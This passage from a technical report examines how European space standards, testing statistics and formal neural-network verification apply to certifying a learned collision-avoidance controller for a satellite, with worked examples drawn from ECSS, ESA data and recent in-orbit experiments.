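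Determinism is the mismatch people most often overstate. In its November 2024 machine learning handbook, ECSS contrasts the "stochastic" nature of machine learning with the deterministic control algorithms for which it wrote its quality requirements. But most of the randomness is in the training. Once developers freeze a network, it normally gives the same output for the same input, as a conventional program does. ECSS also requires proof that every task will finish before its deadline in the worst case. This is easier to prove for a simple feed-forward network, which does the same amount of arithmetic for every input, than for a search for a safe path, which may take longer on a difficult problem.

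The main difficulties with neural networks are that nearly identical inputs may produce very different outputs and that training may not be repeatable. At acceptance, ECSS requires the executable program to be rebuilt from the controlled source code. A supplier can do this with a network by treating its stored parameters as source code. If the supplier instead retrains the network on the same data, it may get a different network that makes different mistakes.

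The standards barely treat data as something to design. The product assurance standard lists ten characteristics of software quality, including reliability, portability and suitability for safety. None covers whether the data represent the conditions in which the software will work, and ECSS acknowledges this in the handbook. The example satellite's data come from a simulator, so a wrong assumption about air drag or tracking errors is a design error. The existing rules would not require a supplier to justify that assumption, even if the supplier controlled every line of the flight code.

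Suppliers already use programs that generate code automatically, and ECSS has a rule for them. If a supplier skips checks on generated code because it relies on the generator, the generator must undergo checks at least as strict as the code would have needed. A training program is also a kind of generator, since it turns examples or rewards into a finished component. If nobody can check that component directly, the rule seems to hold the training software and the simulator to the same grade as the flight software. That would be very expensive for tools that mostly come from outside the space industry. A supplier could reply that it skips nothing, because it tests the trained network thoroughly. The rule does not settle which reading is right.

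Code inspection is the easiest provision to set aside, because ECSS lists full inspection of the source code as only one of the measures a supplier can use for critical software. Others include checking inputs for consistency, isolating failures, independent testing and collecting failure statistics, all of which work with a learned component. ECSS strictly requires only that the supplier choose suitable measures, justify them and apply them, so a supplier can comply without inspecting the source code if the customer accepts the justification.

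### The machine learning handbook

ECSS wrote the handbook because of these gaps. It states that engineers cannot currently verify and validate machine learning for critical applications using the standard requirements. The handbook offers non-binding guidance for grades B, C and D and excludes grade A. ECSS notes that space agencies, including ESA, have no finished standard for engineering or qualifying AI, and that each project has to define its own.

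Its general advice is to follow the existing standards as far as is plausible and to drop activities that need material that does not exist. This is practical, and better than abandoning the standards. But most of the dropped activities would have shown why the software behaves as it does, so the project has to find substitutes for them.

The handbook's answer includes a failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways each component could fail and trace each failure to its effect on the whole system. ECSS supplies a list of failure modes for learned components, which is applied here to the example satellite.

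| Failure mode | Example |
|---|---|
| Function not performed | The network waits through a conjunction that needed a burn |
| Function performed wrongly | It avoids one object by moving into the path of another |
| Function performed at the wrong time | It burns just as the other satellite dodges |
| Too little input | An outage holds up the conjunction messages |
| Too much input | A break-up in orbit produces more messages than the network can take |
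| Incorrect input value | The other operator's ephemeris leaves out a planned burn |
| Input out of range | The covariance is far larger than any in training |
| Wrong type of input | A ground update changes the format of a number |

Engineers can fill in such a table early in a project and with little effort, because they don't need to know how the network works. For the same reason, a table for conventional software would look almost identical. The table shows where the satellite needs protection, but not how often the network will fail. A fuller version of the analysis adds the probability of each failure, but nobody has a reliable figure for the second row if the network was trained in a simulator.

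For this analysis, ECSS also treats the trained model as the smallest unit of software and assumes that training raises no safety questions of its own. That may be reasonable for a component that labels images, because people can count its mistakes afterwards. In the example satellite, however, most of the doubt comes from the simulator and the reward, which the analysis would not cover.

Once a project has listed the failures, ECSS advises it to consider a safeguard for any whose consequences are critical or worse. ECSS favours a safety cage, which is conventional software or hardware that overrides the learned component before it can do harm. It recommends against using one learned component to compensate for another's faults.

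Machine learning and safety engineering still set very different kinds of targets, and the ECSS handbook includes both. As a rule of thumb, ECSS suggests that a classifier performs very well if its F1 score is above 0.9. This score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of real events that the model catches, so a model at 0.9 may miss one dangerous event in ten. ECSS also quotes a typical aviation target, a probability of catastrophe below one in a billion per flight hour. It says the acceptable F1 score depends on how critical the application is, but gives no method for relating that score to a probability of catastrophe.

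The handbook concentrates on supervised learning and on unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabelled data. Like AMLAS, it is not aimed at learning by trial and error, the method used to train the example network.

A binding standard is supposed to follow, numbered ECSS-E-ST-40-02C and titled "Machine learning software engineering, verification and validation". It was on a chart of standards that ECSS (2025) issued in March 2025, and an updated chart from ECSS (2025) that November marked it as "in production or planned". ECSS had not published it by June 2026, when its *Active Standards* listed 144 documents, none of them on machine learning.

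### Grading the example satellite

The example satellite's grade depends first on whether a collision counts as catastrophic. On a plain reading of the severity scale it does, because a collision at orbital speed would probably destroy the satellite, and the scale lists "loss of system" as catastrophic. But the scale lists loss of the mission as critical, one level lower. For a satellite with nobody aboard, losing the system and losing the mission can be the same event, so an operator could argue for the lower rating.

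Debris makes the higher rating harder to avoid. Severe harm to the environment is rated catastrophic, and a cloud of fragments that endangers an orbit for years looks like severe harm if the environment includes orbit. The handbook's version of the scale does not specify whether it does. An operator could argue that the category was meant for toxic fuel and falling wreckage, or that a small collision does only "major" harm, which is rated critical. Neither argument addresses the risk to people in orbit. Fragments from a collision at 500 km would spread over a range of altitudes, and many would sink through the orbits of crewed space stations, which fly about 100 km lower.

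ECSS has taken the stricter view in a related case. The handbook describes a spacecraft that uses a learned component to estimate its distance from another during a rendezvous, and ECSS classes a collision between the two as catastrophic. Although a rendezvous is planned and an encounter with debris is not, a collision with debris could do similar or greater damage because it usually happens at far higher speed.

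Catastrophic seems the right rating for the function of deciding on avoidance manoeuvres. The best objection is that the rating ignores likelihood. Most conjunctions end harmlessly even if nobody acts, yet every program that decides on these manoeuvres would count as performing a catastrophic function, including simple ones that have worked for years. This is a real drawback, but ECSS also ignores likelihood when it rates every other function, and a neural network that can fire a thruster may create a danger that was not there before.

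The consequences follow from the first table. The example satellite has no safeguard, so its network is grade A and falls outside the handbook. To bring it down to grade B, the operator needs a compensating provision, and ECSS allows three kinds:

1. Hardware. A switch that cuts off the thruster could stop a bad burn. It could not make the satellite dodge when the network wrongly decides to wait, so it covers only half the problem.
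2. An operational procedure. Controllers could review the network's decisions and step in when one looks wrong. With several days' warning this might work, and it would spare the operator from writing any grade A software. It would not work for a danger that appears between contacts with the ground.
3. Software. A conventional program on board could apply a threshold to each conjunction and search for a safe burn, overruling the network if necessary. This program would have to be grade A, with full coverage on all three measures and third-party verification.

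The third option is the most complete. Before flying a neural network that avoids collisions, the operator must write conventional software that can also avoid them, to the highest grade. The network could still be useful by saving fuel or interrupting the satellite's work less often, as long as the conventional program steps in only when a limit is near. But the safety argument would depend almost entirely on the conventional program.

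The operator must also isolate the network from the other program. If they share memory on one flight computer and a fault in the network could corrupt the other program, the network goes back up to grade A.

If the operator had rated a collision as only critical, the network would be grade B without any safeguard. The severity rating therefore determines whether the satellite needs a second, independent means of avoiding collisions. ECSS leaves the severity analysis to the supplier and its customer, and operators of neighbouring satellites have no say in it.

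### Proposed repairs

One modest proposal is to amend the existing standards. In 2021, Jonathan Woodburn, a young graduate trainee at ESA, reviewed the product assurance standard and concluded, according to ECSS, that minor updates could make its list of quality characteristics fit machine learning. The additions would probably resemble a list from DEEL, a research consortium with partners from aviation, rail and the car industry. That list includes data quality, robustness and explainability. Such characteristics are easy to add to the standard but difficult to measure, and DEEL itself describes most of them as open challenges.

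Thales Alenia Space (2025), a European satellite manufacturer, identifies gaps in the ECSS standards in slides from September 2025. It proposes a method called Aerosafe, aligned with AMLAS, to manage the uncertainty that remains in a learned component. This is a sensible aim because ECSS grades prescribe how much checking to do but set no tolerable failure rate, so a supplier that has done all the checks has nothing more to do, however much uncertainty remains. Some uncertainty will always remain in a learned component, and a method for managing it is useful only if somebody also decides how much is acceptable.

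Independent verification would also need to change. A third party that receives only the flight code can confirm that the arithmetic is right but learns almost nothing about the network's decisions. It would need the training data or the simulator, the reward function, and the freedom to design its own test encounters, just as the wildfire detector's outside testers chose their own images.

Other projects are working on parts of the problem. The German Space Agency funds VeriKI, which looks for ways to verify neural networks in robots by analysing the trained network, on the grounds that so much depends on its training. VeriKI had passed preliminary results to the ECSS working group by the time the handbook appeared. The rocket maker ArianeGroup is writing an internal procedure for building and certifying learned components. According to ECSS, the procedure's rules on data quality are well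 developed, but the part on certification still needs consolidating. This is to be expected, because engineers know how to write and check a rule about missing or mislabelled data but do not yet agree on what evidence would be enough to certify the resulting component.

### Aviation's attempt

Aviation has worked on the same problem for longer and with far more people. In 2019, the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE set up a joint committee on AI, known as G-34 in the United States and WG-114 in Europe, with more than 500 members. Its first publication listed the ways in which learned components do not fit existing practice, much as the ECSS handbook does for space. The committee then planned a full process standard for developing and certifying these components, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. In its handbook, published in November 2024, ECSS expected space projects to reuse much of this standard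 and gave its planned publication date as 2023. The standard was still a draft in late 2025.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI into three levels by how much a person remains in charge: systems that assist people, systems that work together with them, and systems that act with more independence. EASA published guidance for the first level and then extended it to the second. In November 2025 it proposed formal rules on trustworthy AI for the same two levels, covering supervised and unsupervised learning, and it took comments until February 2026.

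EASA's proposal would not cover the example satellite, because the satellite makes its own decisions and because it learned by trial and error. Either reason would be enough to exclude it. Borrowing from aviation could help a space project whose network advises an analyst on the ground, since the European handbook and the aviation work already overlap a good deal there. Aviation has no finished rules for a network that fires the thruster without human approval. However, an aviation regulator can refuse to let an aircraft fly until its maker produces the evidence, whereas an ECSS requirement binds a satellite operator only if a contract includes it.

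## What testing can and cannot show

If engineers cannot trace a neural network's behaviour to lines of code, most of the evidence for trusting it has to come from testing it in simulation, on flight hardware in a laboratory, or in orbit. Any of these tests may expose a fault, but it is much harder to show that dangerous faults are rare.

### How many tests are enough

Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of all trials and the trials are independent. It passes any one trial with probability 1 − p, and n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. After n passes and no failures, an engineer can ask how large p could be before such a run would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. The limit is where

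(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate.

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million |

If one trial fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and the last row would need 4.7 million trials.

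SpaceX reports that its second-generation satellites each make about 46 avoidance manoeuvres a year. If each manoeuvre counts as one trial, three million trials would take one satellite about 65,000 years and the whole Starlink fleet, at its present rate, about seven years.

The formula also assumes conditions that rarely hold in orbit. Trials must be independent, but satellites in a fleet run the same software and pass through the same space weather, so a quiet week for a thousand satellites does not count as a thousand separate trials. The trials must resemble future use, but traffic changes with every launch. The system must stay the same, but operators update their software. Someone must also be able to tell when a trial has failed.

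### A record without collisions

Telling when a trial has failed is the hardest of these in collision avoidance, because most bad decisions do no visible harm. Starlink's 207,152 manoeuvres in six months give a sense of the problem. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each one answered a conjunction whose risk stood exactly at SpaceX's threshold of 3 in 10 million. The number of collisions to expect if no satellite had moved is

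207,152 × 0.0000003 ≈ 0.06

The chance of getting through the half-year without a collision would then have been about 94% with no avoidance maneuvers and 100% with perfect avoidance, so a collision-free record hardly helps to distinguish the two.

The actual risks varied. Many conjunctions must have had risks above the threshold, while some manoeuvres followed SpaceX's miss-distance rules and may have been made for smaller risks. If the average risk was ten times the threshold, at 3 in a million, there would still have been a 54% chance of a clean record without any manoeuvres. The average would have to reach about 1.4 in 100,000, nearly fifty times the threshold, before a clean record became strong evidence that the manoeuvres had worked.

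A collision-free record is better evidence that the manoeuvres are not causing collisions. If 207,152 manoeuvres without a collision counted as independent trials, the 3/n rule would put the upper limit on the rate of such collisions at about 1.4 per 100,000 manoeuvres.

Operators can also track outcomes that are more frequent than collisions, such as whether the calculated collision probability fell after each burn. SpaceX's list of 22 events in which it did not fall as intended is more informative than the absence of collisions. But this measure relies on the same predicted positions as the decision to burn, so if those are badly wrong, the probabilities before and after the burn are both wrong.

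### ESA's prediction competition

Engineers can at least check forecasts against later tracking. ESA did this on a large scale in a two-month prediction competition that began in October 2019. *Spacecraft Collision Avoidance Challenge* (Uriot, Abay and colleagues, 2020) describes the competition's design and results.

ESA released 199,082 conjunction messages about 15,321 close approaches from 2015 to 2019 for a forecasting competition. Entrants received the messages sent at least two days before each approach, roughly when an operator has to start planning a burn, and had to forecast the collision risk in the last message. Only 515 approaches had a final risk above 1 in a million, which the competition counted as high, and only 30 had one above 1 in 10,000.

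The score was an error divided by a measure of detection, so lower was better:

score = MSE / F₂, where F₂ = 5pq / (4p + q)

MSE is the average squared error in the logarithm of the risk, computed over high-risk events only. F₂ is a variant of the F₁ score that gives more weight to q, the share of high-risk events caught, than to p, the share of alarms that were correct, because a missed danger is worse than a false alarm.

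The naive baseline of forecasting no change from the risk in the latest message scored 0.694. Of the 96 teams, 12 beat it, and the winner scored 0.556.

That improvement of a fifth is less impressive than it looks. The winners first tried machine learning, scored worse than the baseline, and switched to a short list of hand-written thresholds. They refined their entry partly by trial and error against the competition's test data. Their F₂ was 0.733, slightly below the baseline's 0.739, so the whole gain came from closer estimates of the risk value. When Uriot and colleagues later tried the winning rules on 505 new divisions of the data, the average F₂ was 0.516, against 0.600 for the baseline. By testing repeatedly on the same data, the winners had fitted their rules too closely to those data.

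Some entries did better at detection. The third-placed entry used a neural network and beat the baseline on both parts of the score. After the competition, Uriot and colleagues used the 505 divisions to train models based on decision trees, which reached an average F₂ of 0.607, 1.3% above the baseline. The gain is small but too consistent to be luck, and they argue that even 1% could matter when satellites cost millions. They kept these models deliberately simple and expected more careful work to improve the results.

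The errors are more worrying than the average scores. The top ten teams all missed the same 11 of the 150 high-risk events in the test data. In each, the risk jumped from very low to high in the last two days, and the tracking data tended to be unusually uncertain. Operators would most want a warning about events like these, but the earlier messages showed no visible trend for a model to learn.

ESA's data are also missing some of the most dangerous conjunctions. When a satellite had manoeuvred, ESA deleted the messages from before the burn, because the burn had changed the outcome. ESA was right to delete them, and any operator's records would have the same gap.

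### The storm of May 2024

A model can also do well on every available test and then meet conditions that none of its data covered, a problem called distribution shift. The geomagnetic storm of 10–12 May 2024 is an example. It was the largest in over 20 years, so ESA's data from 2015 to 2019 contain nothing like it. Clouds of charged particles from solar eruptions heated the upper atmosphere and made it expand. Satellites in low orbit suddenly met denser air, which increased drag.

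In *Satellite Drag Analysis During the May 2024 Gannon Geomagnetic Storm*, Parker and Linares (2024) tracked the storm's effects across the whole catalogue of objects in low orbit. Slides from a space-weather meeting at the National Academies (2025) add figures for Aura, a NASA satellite at about 695 km.

| Measure | Before the storm, or predicted | During the storm |
|---|---|---|
| Air density at 400 km, from a model | normal | up to 6 times normal |
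| Height lost by the satellite Kanopus-V 3 | 38 m a day | 180 m a day |
| Height lost by Aura | 37.5 m a day (predicted) | 70 m a day |
| Active satellites manoeuvring in low orbit | about 300 | thousands, nearly half the total |

Even a day ahead, official US forecasts underestimated the storm's initial rise in geomagnetic activity by 100 to 300 on an index that peaked at 400. Parker and Linares think this is probably because the forecasts assume activity will stay close to its present level. The naive baseline in ESA's competition makes the same assumption, which works well until conditions change abruptly.

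Poor drag forecasts made position forecasts inaccurate. William Parker told a conference that SpaceX's predictions for its own satellites were off by 20 km after one day, according to SpaceNews' *geomagnetic storms cause mass migrations of satellites*. He said collision avoidance doesn't work with errors that large.

In the earlier worked example, raising the standard deviation along the long axis from 500 m to 20 km would cut the calculated probability from 92 in a million to about 4 in a million, and an operator using NASA's threshold would see no reason to worry. That assumes the covariance had grown to match the real error. If it had not, the calculation would use the wrong position and understate the uncertainty.

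Most of the satellites that manoeuvred belonged to Starlink, whose software raised them automatically as they lost height. Light Reading's *SpaceX, Iridium boast of resilience during geomagnetic storm* reported that SpaceX credited automatic stationkeeping and collision avoidance, along with years of experience, for bringing its roughly 6,000 satellites through the storm. Parker and Linares, however, conclude that unpredictable drag and mass manoeuvring together made it very difficult or impossible to identify conjunctions during the storm and for days afterwards. These accounts can both be true, because the automation kept Starlink's satellites at their intended heights but also made everyone else's predictions of their positions out of date.

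Geomagnetic storms of the strongest class occur only two or three times in an 11-year solar cycle, according to the National Weather Service, so five years of training records may not include one. Weaker storms can also do damage. In February 2022, a long but minor storm led to the loss of 38 of the 49 Starlink satellites that SpaceX had just launched.

Conventional software can also fail in a geomagnetic storm, but a reviewer can work out from a written rule what it would do if drag were six times normal. With a neural network, engineers usually have to think of that case in advance and run the network on it.

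### Learned controllers in orbit

Since 2025, several teams have let learned components control real spacecraft. Most of these components have controlled only attitude. They are easier to train than components that also control position, and their mistakes are usually less dangerous.

The University of Würzburg tested a neural network on InnoCube, a 4.2 kg satellite at about 520 km. Once a second, the network read 39 numbers about the satellite's state and set the torque on three reaction wheels, which turn the satellite by spinning the other way. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes how the network was trained by trial and error in a simulator. The last round of training alone covered a billion simulated seconds, or about 32 years. The team varied the satellite's mass distribution, sensor noise and magnetic disturbances so that the network would not depend on exact values.

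The first test took place on 30 October 2025. Djebko and colleagues published results from 16 manoeuvres, the first by an earlier version of the network, and in all of them the satellite settled to within 1 degree of its target on every axis. InnoCube's conventional controller met the same standard in only 5 of 13 manoeuvres, but the comparison is weak because the controller's designers had tuned it for a mission that needed accuracy of only about 17 degrees. The measurements came only from the satellite's gyroscopes, so they show how well the network followed its sensors but not exactly where the satellite pointed.

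The most useful result is the set of differences between the simulator and the real satellite. A wheel could take up to 20 seconds to respond after being switched on. Wheels sometimes ignored commands near zero speed, and their speed readings could jump by more than 150 revolutions a minute. The simulator included none of this behaviour. Six identical turns took 36 to 38 seconds each in simulation but 44 to 96 seconds in orbit. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026), a survey, points out that comparing the commands with the wheel speeds and the satellite's attitude made it possible to tell slow wheels from false readings.

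A safety cage was set to shut the network off if the satellite turned too fast or a wheel exceeded its limits, and no experiment could last longer than 15 minutes. The cage never had to intervene, which is a good sign for the network, but it also means the flights did not test whether the cage would have worked in an emergency.

The US Naval Research Laboratory tested a neural network that controlled position as well as attitude on Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot that uses fans to fly inside the International Space Station. *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY) International Space Station Astrobee Testing* (Chapin, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) describes a session of about seven minutes on 27 May 2025, in which seven of eight attempted manoeuvres succeeded. In the first attempt at docking, the robot's position error grew too large, and its software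 switched to the standard controller, which held it still. The cause may have been a fault in how the robot estimated its position. A person ordered a second attempt, which succeeded. The experiment showed that a learned controller could control the robot, but the standard controller was more accurate in the published comparisons.

In July 2026 the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL, 2026) announced that a neural network had steered a small satellite during a single orbit. Engineers could see how a monitor and a runtime safeguard would have responded, but both ran in "shadow mode", with no power to intervene. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) appears to describe the same flight. The network had to keep a sensor pointed within 30 degrees of a target and at least 45 degrees away from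 the Sun. When the Sun came too close to the target, the network correctly stopped tracking the target.

Before the flight, the team ran thousands of simple simulations, ten tests on the flight processor and eight that added real attitude-control hardware. In the processor tests, they found two problems that the simulations had missed. The network was sending commands too often for the satellite to settle between them, and the software had an error in how it calculated those commands.

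Hobbs and colleagues conclude that ground tests can accurately predict behaviour in orbit. Their evidence is encouraging, but they compared the ground and flight results after rerunning the tests from the satellite's actual starting position, which they explain nobody could have known precisely before the flight. The agreement shows that the simulators represented this satellite well in this scenario, but not how well they would predict a different one.

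These demonstrations show that a network trained in simulation can run on a small flight computer and control a real spacecraft, including one whose hardware behaves in ways the simulator did not model. This was uncertain beforehand. The flights provide very little information about failure rates, however. Even if InnoCube's 16 manoeuvres were independent trials of one network, the true failure rate could be as high as 17%. For Astrobee, with one failure in eight, the limit is 47%.

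None of the three teams tested decisions about whether to manoeuvre to avoid another object, where mistakes are much harder to see. ESA is funding guidelines for testing machine-learning components, but the project's trial cases are fault detection in telemetry, camera-based navigation and Earth observation.

Some components now change after ground testing. *Learning in Orbit* (2026) describes a spacecraft on which engineers trained a model of thermal images in August 2025 and used it in attitude control. Strictly speaking, each round of training produces a new component, so the count of failure-free trials restarts at zero.

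### Searching for rare failures

Simulation avoids the counterfactual problem because engineers can run the same encounter with and without the dodge. They can also start every trial on a collision course. Suppose 1 in 10,000 conjunctions is a true collision course and the example satellite's network fails to escape from 1% of them. The remaining risk is then 1 in a million per conjunction, and 300 trials without a collision are enough to support the 1% figure.

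An avoidance maneuver can also turn a harmless pass into a collision. Nearly all conjunctions are harmless passes, so showing that this second risk is at most 1 in a million would still take three million trials, unless something else checks each planned burn. A simple simulator can run that many, but flight hardware runs in real time, so three million ten-minute trials on one test bench would take 57 years.

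Subset simulation reduces the number of runs by approaching a rare event in stages. For the example satellite it might work like this:

1. Simulate 1,000 random encounters and record how closely the satellite passes the other object after the network has made its decision.
2. Keep the closest 100. If they all passed within 3 km, the chance of passing that close is about 1 in 10.
3. Make small random changes to those 100 encounters to produce 900 more, favouring realistic conditions and rejecting any change that takes the miss beyond 3 km.
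4. Keep the closest 100 of the new thousand, which gives a smaller distance, and repeat.

If a tenth of the runs in the sixth batch end in collision, the estimated probability is (1/10)⁶, or 1 in a million. The calculation takes 5,500 runs. The method works well when collisions lie at the end of a series of ever closer misses. It may miss failures in a neural network, which can handle every near miss correctly and then fail abruptly on an unusual combination of inputs that the search never approached.

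Adaptive stress testing looks for failures more directly. A second program, often trained by trial and error, controls the disturbances in the simulator, such as tracking errors, changes in drag and burns by the other satellite. It is rewarded for causing a collision, and rewarded more if the disturbances are plausible. Engineers can then study and fix the likely routes to failure that it finds. The method doesn't estimate the failure rate, and a search that finds nothing may have missed failures that exist. Hobbs and colleagues used this method on their network in a simple simulator, where each run takes little computing time.

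Neither method can find a failure whose cause is missing from the simulator. InnoCube's developers measured their sensors in a vacuum chamber and refined their model with data from orbit, but the simulator lacked the 20-second delay in the wheels.

Omitting storms from the simulations, for example, could hide a failure rate well above the target. The strongest storms occur two or three times per solar cycle and last about two days each, so they take up roughly 1 day in 800. Suppose the example network never makes a fatal mistake in quiet conditions but makes one in 1% of conjunctions during a storm. Its overall failure rate would be about 12 in a million, twelve times the target, even though it had completed three million simulations of quiet conditions without a failure. The operator could simulate storms separately and weight the results by how often storms occur, but the drag and tracking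 errors in those simulations would have to be based on very few real storms. Only one storm of that size has struck since satellites filled low orbit.

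## What mathematical proof can and cannot show

A test checks a neural network on one input at a time. A proof can cover every input in a region at once, including rare combinations that no tester thought to try. Goodloe, in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, sets out the task for a network that computes y = f(x). An engineer chooses a region D of inputs and a property φ, and then has to show that

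for every x in D, φ(x, f(x)) is true.

A program that tries to prove that a property holds for every input in a set D can find a proof, find a counterexample (an input in D that breaks the property), or run out of time without an answer.

### Two neurons by hand

Take a network with one input x, two neurons a and b, and one output y. Each neuron replaces a negative total with zero:

a = max(0, x)
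b = max(0, x − 1)
y = a − b

Suppose that x ranges from 0 to 2 and that y, a thruster command, must never exceed 1.5. Interval propagation carries the range of possible values through the network one step at a time. If x is between 0 and 2, then a is between 0 and 2, and b is between 0 and 1. The highest y these ranges allow pairs the largest a with the smallest b, and the lowest does the reverse, so y lies between −1 and 2. Because this range extends above 1.5, it does not prove that y stays within the limit.

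The property is still true. As x rises from 0 to 1, y rises with it, and then y stays at 1. The bounds are loose because the calculation did not account for both neurons receiving the same x. Since a can equal 2 only when x is 2, and b can equal 0 only when x is 1 or less, those two values can't occur together. In a deep network, each layer's ranges are computed from the loose ranges of the layer before, so the bounds usually get looser with each layer.

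One remedy is to cut the input range into pieces and repeat the calculation on each.

| Range of x | Range of a | Range of b | Bounds on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 1 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 1.5 to 2 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 |

No piece exceeds 1.5, which proves the property. The method requires a lot of computation when there are many inputs, since cutting each of ten inputs into four gives over a million pieces.

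It often takes less computation to bound each neuron with formulas instead of fixed numbers. Over this range, b is at least x − 1 and at most x/2. Since a equals x here, y is at most x − (x − 1) = 1 and at least x − x/2 = x/2, which is never below 0. These straight-line bounds give the exact range of y in this example, but in a larger network they are somewhat loose at every neuron that might be either on or off.

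Exact methods remove the slack by treating each neuron's "on" and "off" states as separate cases. Thirty undecided neurons give up to 2³⁰ cases, about a billion. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) notes that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case. The leading tools therefore compute straight-line bounds first and split only the cases that remain undecided, a strategy called branch and bound.

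How much a tool can prove about a neural network depends on the network and the property. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes one trial on image classifiers whose developers had trained them to make proofs easier. Even so, a leading tool given 1,000 seconds per problem ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 problems. The competition also includes a classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of the problems set for that classifier allow only a single pixel to change.

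### Aircraft that turn away from each other

The standard test for these tools comes from aviation. ACAS Xu tells an unmanned aircraft which way to turn to avoid another aircraft. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) recounts that the system's rules filled a lookup table of several gigabytes, and researchers proposed compressing the table into small neural networks. The test set has 45 of these networks, each with 300 neurons, five inputs that describe the encounter and five outputs that score the possible advisories. A typical property to check is that the network never reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and closing.

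There are ten properties and 186 combinations of property and network. Early attempts took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each combination.

Most of this work concerns single decisions, but a collision results from a series of them. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the closed loop, in which each advisory changes the aircraft's path and therefore the network's next input. They found the early prototype networks unsafe even when they assumed perfect sensors, instant compliance with advisories and an intruder that flies straight.

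A simpler relative, VerticalCAS, shows how much a closed-loop proof can depend on its assumptions. It uses nine networks of 100 neurons each to advise a pilot to climb or descend. In a test problem described in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), an aircraft descends towards another about 130 feet below it and must stay more than 100 feet away vertically at each of the next ten one-second steps. The pilot may respond to an advisory more or less sharply.

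| Initial rate of descent | Pilot responds with middling acceleration | Pilot responds in the worst allowed way |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 feet per second | proved | proved |
| 22.5 feet per second | proved | violation found |
| 25.5 feet per second | violation found | violation found |
| 28.5 feet per second | violation found | violation found |

Each answer took under half a second. The second row has the same networks in both columns, and whether they are safe depends on the pilot.

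Engineers could run similar checks on individual decisions by the example satellite's network. To test whether the network treats every low collision probability as safe, they could try to prove that it never rules out a burn for any conjunction with, say, a predicted miss distance under 1 km and a standard deviation over 5 km. They could also try to prove that a smaller predicted miss distance, with everything else equal, never changes the decision from a burn to a wait. Ladner and colleagues' test problems include properties of this kind for other networks.

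### Docking as a proof problem

For spacecraft, the usual closed-loop test is docking in two dimensions, because the motion is simple. With x as the distance outward from the Earth and y as the distance along the orbit, both measured from the target, the equations are

ẍ = 3n²x + 2nẏ + Fx/m
ÿ = −2nẋ + Fy/m

Dots denote rates of change, Fx and Fy are the thrusts, m is the spacecraft's mass (12 kg in the benchmark), and n is the target's angular speed around the Earth, 0.001027 radians per second. These Clohessy-Wiltshire equations are linear, so doubling every position, velocity and thrust doubles the accelerations. The spacecraft's speed in m/s must stay below 0.2 + 2n × its distance from the target in metres, which is about 0.4 m/s at 100 m.

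Reachability analysis follows all possible trajectories together:

1. Draw a box around every position and velocity the spacecraft might start with.
2. Bound the network's thrust over the whole box.
3. Put the box and the range of thrusts through the equations to get a set that contains every state the spacecraft could reach by the next decision.
4. Check this set, and the states on the way to it, against the speed limit, then repeat from step 2.

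If every set obeys the limit, the property holds up to the last step. If one does not, the spacecraft may be unsafe, or the sets may simply be too large. (Mission planners, which choose among separate tasks, call for model checking instead.)

The sets grow for the same reason as the bounds in the two-neuron network. Suppose a controller halves the spacecraft's velocity every second. If the velocity is between −1 and 1 m/s, the commanded change is between −0.5 and 0.5 m/s. A tool that adds the two ranges as if they were independent gives a new velocity range of −1.5 to 1.5 m/s. After ten steps, its upper bound on speed is 58 m/s, but the true limit is 1 mm/s. Tracking how thrust depends on velocity prevents this but takes more computation.

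The table compares published results for docking. CORA and JuliaReach are reachability programs.

| Source | Network | Start region | Property and horizon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sasaki and colleagues, CORA | two hidden layers of 256 neurons | 70–106 m along each axis, up to 0.28 m/s along each | speed limit for 40 s | undecided after 95 s |
| Sasaki and colleagues, JuliaReach | same | same | same | undecided after 7 s |
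| Sasaki and colleagues, JuliaReach | same | same positions, half the velocities | same | proved in 7 s |
| Mandal and colleagues | five networks used in turn, each with two hidden layers of 20 neurons | within 11 m along each axis | speed limit, and eventual docking | proved in 5.7 hours, including training |

Simulations suggest that the larger network is safe over the full start region, but the docking problem is still unsolved. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents a new tool that produced results on 10 of 12 closed-loop problems, two more than the next-best tool. Neither the new tool nor any of the others could settle the docking problem.

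Sasaki and colleagues blame the curved shape of the speed limit. The start region also leaves almost no margin below that limit. At its nearest corner, 99 m from the target, the limit is 0.403 m/s and the fastest permitted start is 0.396 m/s. A 1 N thruster, as in Mandal and colleagues' version, can change the spacecraft's speed by 0.08 m/s in a second, more than ten times that margin. Halving the starting velocities widens the margin to 0.2 m/s, which probably explains why JuliaReach then succeeded.

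Mandal and colleagues trained a second network, called a certificate, that gives every state a number, so they didn't have to follow the spacecraft step by step. The number must be at most 1 at the start, more than 1 in every unsafe state, and lower after each step until the spacecraft docks. If these conditions hold, the spacecraft can never enter an unsafe state, because its number never rises. It must also dock eventually, because the number can't fall forever. The proof therefore only has to check one step from each state whose number is at most 1.

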